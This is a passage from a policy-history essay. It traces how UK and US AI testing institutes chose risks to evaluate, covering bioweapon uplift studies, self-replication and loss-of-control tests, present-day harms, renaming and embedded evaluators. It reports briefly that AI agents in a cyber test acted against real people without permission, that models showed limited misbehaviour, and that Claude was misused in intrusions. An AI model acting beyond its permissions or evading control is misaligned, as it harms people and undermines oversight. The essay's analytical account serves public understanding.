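Their example is misinformation. A capability test can show how often a model gets facts wrong. Showing whether anyone believes those errors requires a study of users, and the answer may depend on how clearly the product labels its output. Whether public trust suffers depends on wider conditions, such as the presence of fact-checkers. Each layer adds context, and evaluators can work on all three at once.

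This gives the measurement argument some support, because a small team with a few weeks of early access can do a fair amount at the first layer and very little at the third. But the framework doesn't separate catastrophic risks from present-day harms by layer. Weidinger and colleagues include stereotypes and differences in how well a model performs for different groups or languages in the first layer. AISI's career-advice test had already found a bias at that layer, without any users.

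They also counted existing evaluations. By 10 October 2023 they had found 83 for what they call representation harms, such as stereotyping. They found especially few for several other kinds of harm, including leaks of private or hazardous information. This also weakens the supply explanation, because if governments had simply used existing tests, they would have tested for stereotypes more than anything else.

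The 83 evaluations did not provide very good coverage. About one in six dealt with gender and occupation, 60 dealt only with text, and the set neglected age, religion, disability, nationality and social class. AISI's career test, which covered class, began to fill one of those gaps within weeks.

Catastrophic risks often depend on how people use a model. A model may answer questions about viruses without helping anyone make one. Weidinger and colleagues therefore include in the second layer the question of how easily people can use a model for malicious ends. OpenAI's biology researchers similarly designed a study of GPT-4 around human volunteers, because they thought a fixed set of questions could not capture how people prompt a model, correct it and ask again.

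A better version of the measurement argument, that a question set can sometimes rule out a danger, withstands this objection. A model that knows almost no microbiology can't be much help to any bioterrorist. No bias test can rule out unfairness in this way, because a model that advises rich and poor teenagers equally might still rank tenants unfairly. In 2023 this difference was a sensible reason to test models' knowledge of microbiology first. That reason has since weakened because models now score highly, and a high score doesn't rule out the danger.

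Manipulation doesn't fit either side of the argument. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed persuasion twice among AISI's priorities, once as something malicious actors might exploit and once as a harm to society. A fraudster's chatbot that wins a victim's trust and a companion app that keeps a lonely user talking may rely on the same ability. Testers can't measure that ability from the model's answers alone, since they need to know whether anyone changed their mind, but they can have volunteers talk to the model before its release. If ease of measurement had decided the agenda, persuasion would have appeared on it only once. Whether a government treats persuasion as a security risk or a societal one probably depends more on who classifies it than on how easy it is to measure.

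### Two biology studies in January 2024

When governments began testing whether models could help with biological weapons, there was little evidence that models gave real help. Two studies appeared in January 2024, after the Bletchley summit and shortly before AISI published its agenda. Both compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet.

For the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues recruited researchers to play attackers in teams of three. Each of the twelve main teams planned a biological attack for one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Three further teams had different skills, including one with experts in getting round safeguards.

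Specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of √(1.25 × 4.50), or 2.37. A simple average would have been 2.88.

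Plans made with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to work. The team of safeguard experts scored highest, at 5.24, but its members credited their reading of published research more than the model. Their plan also did not go through the final round of scoring, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

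OpenAI ran a larger, shorter study, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to release.

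| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The gain in completeness may also be overstated, because models write long answers while people with a search engine don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI called the result a mild uplift at most.

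Gryphon Scientific, a small firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. It was also a contractor to the British Taskforce, so a company and a government were drawing on its expertise in the same months.

Neither study could have detected a moderate effect. RAND mainly compared eight plans with four others, and each team's skills seem to have mattered more than the model. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised RAND's public conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. The data supported only the weaker claim that nobody had yet shown an increase. RAND's models also refused many questions, so the study partly measured their safeguards.

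Officials therefore prioritised biology in 2023 based on a forecast that future models would be dangerous. The best experiments available soon afterwards showed that existing models probably made little difference. Acting on a forecast is reasonable when the possible harm is enormous and the technology is changing fast. But it meant that the priority depended largely on judgement about the future, and in 2023 the most developed forecasts came from the safety community and the AI companies.

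### The later record on catastrophic risks

The forecast was largely right about capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems that the institute tested over two years, including models released up to October 2025. These three results come from tests of cyber skills and autonomy.

| Test | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% completed | 50% |
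| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% | Over 60% |

In 2024, models first beat specialists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions, which were hard enough that the specialists averaged 38%. When people without scientific training used a model, their odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet. Anthropic reported that its models were also outperforming experts on a test of virology troubleshooting, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that models can already guide a motivated user towards a weapon, which is nearly the opposite of what RAND concluded in January 2024.

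Evidence from hands-on laboratory work is less clear. In the eight-week trial of beginners in 2025, Hong and colleagues found that access to models did not raise the share who finished the core tasks, though the group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When they pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (making success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

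Many people took that trial to mean that beginners lacked hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause, which was that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because it included anyone who requested the right fragments, even among several wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments with the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded, so hands-on skill was a smaller barrier than it had seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

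Public laboratories had also begun running tests by then. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos researchers describe a pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein, with or without an AI model. OpenAI has started testing how much a model can do without a person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which an outside company had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

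Evidence of real misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The biology cases are more ambiguous. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 the company shut down work by several scientists because it could not tell whether their research was legitimate. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that one case involved a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, which could have served vaccine research or a weapon. None of the cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

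Models' ability to act autonomously has grown much faster than the evidence that they would use it against their owners' wishes. METR reported in March 2025 that the length of task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were good at the early steps of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. Its tests were simplified, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, though it found limited misbehaviour in particular contexts. The people who designed the twelve tasks in 2023 were right that the ability was worth tracking, but their deeper worry, that a model might use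 it against its owners' wishes, is still a forecast.

### The later record on present-day harms

In hindsight, people who worried about harm to users look at least as justified, and there were warning signs in 2023. That March, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. In October, a British court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. A chatbot had encouraged his plan. A month after the sentencing, the government's founding paper for AISI mentioned chatbots "encouraging harmful actions".

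The problem grew with the number of users. In October 2024 an American mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI. That October OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Distressed people may turn to a chatbot for help, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, but it does show how many people at risk its replies could affect. According to the UK AI Security Institute, more than a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company.

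AISI deserves some credit for singling out psychological effects early, though it took longer to produce results on them than on cyber or biology.

One of the invented cases in the government's March 2023 white paper involved sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. It judged almost 3,000 of them to be criminal. Pre-deployment testing of frontier models would have done little to prevent this, because the offenders mostly used freely available image generators on their own computers.

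By 2026 a frontier company's own product was generating sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, produced about three million of them in eleven days around the new year. A simple test before release could have shown whether Grok would edit a photograph to undress a real person.

British law prevented proper testing of whether models could make sexual abuse images of children, even though police and a specialist charity were already working on this present-day harm. Making such an image was a crime even for someone checking a model's safeguards, so neither developers nor the charity could test properly. The government proposed an exemption for approved testers in November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit.

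### Why a good outcome doesn't reveal the motive

AISI's cyber results show that cyber was worth testing, but they don't show why officials chose it. The results would be the same whether officials had chosen the subject after careful comparison, because GCHQ insisted on it, or because Trail of Bits happened to be available.

Later events offer indirect evidence about the motive. Many of the catastrophic capabilities did appear, so an intelligent official could have anticipated them without much help. Had they never appeared, it would be more plausible that only outside pressure could have made officials take them seriously. Their appearance makes the demand and capacity-gap explanations more believable, but it doesn't count against the supply explanation, because borrowed evaluators can be both influential and right.

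The record is also uneven because of what governments chose to measure. AISI can chart progress towards self-replication because it built a set of tests and ran them on successive models. It has published no such series for the career test, so nobody can look up whether the models of 2025 still steered the children of affluent parents towards diplomacy.

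## Whether the emphasis lasted once governments had their own testers

Britain's emphasis on catastrophic risks mostly lasted once the government had researchers of its own, which suggests that it wasn't testing for those risks mainly because its outside evaluators had tests for them. AISI has more than four times as many technical staff as it had in early 2024, and it still works mostly on cyberattack, biology and loss of control. It also does far more work than it used to on how AI influences people. Bias, which it tested for the Bletchley summit, is now officially outside its focus.

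This counts against the supply explanation, but not decisively, because a temporary shortage can have lasting effects. The government may have built teams, software and agreements with companies around the first tests, or replaced its outside evaluators with employees who thought much as they did.

### A team of more than 100

AISI had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 30 by May. In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) put the number at over 100. AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) and more than 30 by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

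The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million a year. The American testing body was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A team of 23 preparing its first results had to leave a lot out. AISI now has over 100 technical staff and much more capacity to choose what it tests, so its omissions are better evidence of what its managers or ministers want.

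The AI Security Institute's research leaders, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Jade Leung, came from AI companies and Oxford. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). None of the three came from the four core safety organisations that partnered with Britain in 2023, though Irving specialises in alignment, one of those organisations' main concerns.

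The security services gained a more direct role. Adam Beaumont, who was running AISI by late 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. A year later the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnikell had been the Taskforce's head of safety in 2023, so at least one person who ran the early programme is still in charge of it.

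### What the larger team works on

The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough idea of the balance between the risks it works on. It published about 40 posts between January and late October 2026, of which nine have "cyber" in the title and two are labelled as the work of its Human Influence team. No post title since the list begins in February 2024 mentions bias, discrimination or privacy.

Counting titles is a crude measure because it gives a short announcement the same weight as a year-long experiment, and because AISI keeps much of its research private. But AISI's descriptions of its teams and tests show a similar pattern.

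| Subject promised in November 2023 | What AISI has done with it since mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Regular tests, with two new studies of biological AI tools in October 2026 |
| Cyberattack | Regular tests, including simulated attacks with many steps |
| Self-copying | Its own set of tests, RepliBench, published in spring 2025 |
| Deception and loss of control | Research on alignment, on monitoring models and on sabotage |
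| Persuasion and psychological effects | A Human Influence team and large experiments with people |
| Privacy | Leaks of sensitive information, in an international exercise in July 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | No published tests, and outside its focus since February 2025 |

The work on human influence is the best evidence that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did more than continue its first programme. In September 2024 it published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. A year later it reported on how people use chatbots to find political information. Its first paper in *Science*, in December 2025, examined what makes chatbots persuasive, and Beaumont said it had over 76,000 participants. AISI has also used randomised trials to measure emotional dependence on AI.

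In 2026 the team found that a user's phrasing affects how much a model flatters or agrees with them. It also built a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covering five languages and both text and speech.

This roughly matches what AISI announced in February 2024, when it singled out psychological and epistemic effects, and it also fits Summerfield's background. So the available expertise probably still shapes the agenda, even though the experts now work for the government. That gives some support to the supply explanation, but only in a broad sense that no longer involves borrowing outside experts.

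The work also fits a security programme better than work on discrimination does. The institute's website says it studies how AI could be "used to influence people's views and reduce individual autonomy", which suggests deliberate use by someone such as a foreign state or a fraudster. Discrimination, such as a model giving less ambitious advice to a poorer teenager, usually involves no perpetrator for the security services to pursue.

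### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks from AI. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

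Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper's promise to test for bias, but it fits AISI's first published results, which had left bias out.

Ilott and Leung had similarly written in November 2024 that AISI focused particularly on "the gravest of risks", although they still listed impacts on society among the five areas it tested.

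Some people saw American influence in Kyle's announcement. Fortune (2025) noted that it resembled the new American administration's message against being risk-averse about AI. Britain may well have chosen the wording and timing with Washington in mind. But the new administration's influence can't be why Britain left bias out of the May 2024 results, because Joe Biden was still president then.

Kyle explained the change more fully ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it met public expectations of such a body, but cited no evidence of what the public expected (Kyle, 2025). He also pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. AISI's own tests support that claim, and the rise is a good reason to do more security work, though a weaker reason to stop testing for bias.

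Kyle wrote that bias was a matter for two other programmes in his department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt. This repeated the capacity-gap explanation and had the same weakness as in 2023, because neither programme, as Kyle described them, would routinely test new frontier models for discrimination.

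Critics objected to both parts of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute (2025) worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory because it thought frontier models had weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, noted in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that AISI had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public material and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". She also thought the new research agenda left little room for work on human influence. The persuasion study and the later work on flattery suggest she was too pessimistic about that, but AISI has published nothing on unequal outcomes to prove her wrong about discrimination.

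### The American institute loses "safety" too

The American government made a similar change four months after Britain. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed inside NIST and became the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested.

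MeriTalk reported Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Yet he kept the security tests. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him promising a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look at foreign influence through AI systems made by America's adversaries.

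Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks therefore continued after the change of government. Lutnick's examples did not include models evading human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's 2023 order. This would make sense if security officials wanted tests for weapons and hacking anyway, while interest in loss of control depended more on particular people. But Lutnick was only giving examples, so the omission may mean little.

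It is hard to say what the American body tests for now. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

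One of CAISI's last public results appeared in July 2026, when it and AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That test fits Lutnick's priorities from a year earlier. The new name is weak evidence that worry about uncontrollable AI has returned to Washington, because it doesn't show which risks are being tested.

### Why the emphasis lasted

Some of the early choices had become hard to reverse. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests had taken thousands of hours to build. A series of results is also most useful when the tests stay roughly the same, so testers have a reason to rerun the old tests on every new model.

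AISI has extended METR's measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, to track progress in hacking, a subject for which it had originally turned to Trail of Bits. It also developed RepliBench, a British government test of self-replication that builds on the test it had borrowed from ARC Evals.

The institute dropped bias and found the staff for a new team on crime. The difficulty of changing course does not explain this decision, since it would have been a reason to keep the career test, which was part of the institute's first work.

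Hiring from the safety community probably mattered most for loss of control. In a 2026 advert for a team advised by Irving, the AI Security Institute asked for people with a strong record in "technical AI safety or adjacent fields" and said they might work with METR and FAR, another safety organisation. In an advert for its red team that September, the institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among its staff's former employers. People hired this way are likely to propose more research on alignment and control, and their managers are likely to understand why it matters.

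But a team that studies whether models hide their aims has to recruit people who know the subject, so these adverts are weak evidence about AISI as a whole. Other staff came from the intelligence agencies and universities. AISI has also advertised for a Societal Impacts team that draws on computational social science. The team's listed subjects were crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets or money). Discrimination was not listed, though many social scientists study it.

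New governments' own security priorities explain more of the record, especially on biology and cyber. Britain has had three prime ministers from two parties since the Taskforce began, and support for the institute has grown under each. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, gave it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). He also announced £165 million for protection against biological threats, most of it for a new AI laboratory, and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. A non-profit having a test ready in 2023 doesn't explain spending on this scale. The explicit decision not to cover bias also came from a minister, although the public record doesn't show whether AISI's managers had asked for it.

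Political demand and the testers' influence are harder to separate for loss of control. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans had to stay in control of AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript in which he quotes a letter from AISI warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham said his intervention had come from AISI, talks with the leading companies and conversations with other leaders. The government's own testers had therefore helped to alarm a prime minister, as outsiders had in 2023 before he hired some of them as testers.

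Government testers also had better evidence about loss of control. In one of AISI's cyber tests that year, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Any testing body would have trouble ignoring that result, regardless of who had first put the risk on its agenda.

### Borrowed evaluators inside the companies

In 2025 the government was still hiring an outside partner to work on cyber and autonomy, and AISI staff continue to collaborate with METR. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names Apollo Research and Faculty, two of the Taskforce's partners, as part of an industry that has grown up around AISI. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes now also depend on AISI to some extent, since they use Inspect, its free testing software.

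METR and Apollo have meanwhile come to work more closely with the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

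Government testers may have less access. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers did not receive information about how companies train and build their leading models, although AISI describes its access to their methods as privileged. AISI also has no legal power to demand a model. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

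Britain therefore relied on outsiders only temporarily for the testing skills it lacked in 2023. AISI can now design and run the kind of autonomy test for which it once needed ARC Evals. Britain's reliance on outsiders for knowledge of what happens inside the companies has been less temporary. For example, ministers who want independent evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research may have to rely on METR, which published an assessment of this at Anthropic in November.

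Burnham seems comfortable with this arrangement. One of the four principles he gave MPs was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

The companies and the evaluators made the 2026 agreements between themselves. In 2023, a government that disliked its partners' choice of risks could have hired someone else. The UK government now has less say over which risks embedded assessors examine, unless Parliament gives it powers that AISI still lacks.
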